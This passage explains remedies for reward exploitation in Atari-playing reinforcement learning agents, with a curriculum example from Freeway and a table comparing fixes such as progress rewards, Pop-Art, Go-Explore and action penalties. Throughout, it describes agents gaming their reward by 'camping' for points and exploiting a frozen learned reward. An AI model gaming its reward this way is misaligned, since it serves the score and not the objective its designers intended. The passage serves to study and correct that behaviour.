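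Starting on an easier version of a game can help an agent find the reward. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, C51 agents without frame skipping never learned to cross. Delfosse and colleagues stopped the cars for the first 7 million steps and let them move again for the last 3 million. The agents first learned that reaching the other side scores points, then learned to avoid traffic. Training ended on the ordinary game, which matters because an agent that plays well only in the altered game has not solved the original problem.

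The table sets these remedies beside action penalties.

| Cause of the camping | Remedy | Evidence | Knowledge of the game required |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score pays more for camping than for the intended objective | Reward for progress | Kangaroo agents finished the level every time, but also had fewer ways to punch | The route and the player's position |
| Same | Rewards drafted by a language model | Kangaroo agents climbed further with separate skills; one combined reward failed | The manual, object positions and someone to correct the draft |
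| Clipping hides large rewards | Value rescaling or Pop-Art | Higher scores in Bowling and Ms. Pac-Man, lower in Time Pilot | None |
| The agent never finds better play | Go-Explore | Above the human average in 11 hard games; no test on camping | None in the basic version |
| The agent finds better play but is too unskilled to profit from it | Pretraining on skills | Two of three kinds of agent reached the top floor in Kangaroo every time, the third in half its games | Skills, rules, rewards and object positions |
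| The designer can't write the objective as a formula | Learning from comparisons | Agents exploit the learned reward once it is frozen | People who can judge play |
| The agent has stopped scoring | End the episode after a time without reward | Has no effect on a camper that keeps scoring | None |
| A safe spot with a steady supply of enemies | Different starting places, enemies or levels | Kangaroo agents reached the young kangaroo when some games began higher up | How the game stores its objects in memory |
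| Camping earns more in total, but intended play earns more per shot | Action penalty | No controlled Atari test; fewer loops in Pokémon Red, where other things changed too | Which buttons to charge for, and the rewards and shots of both policies |
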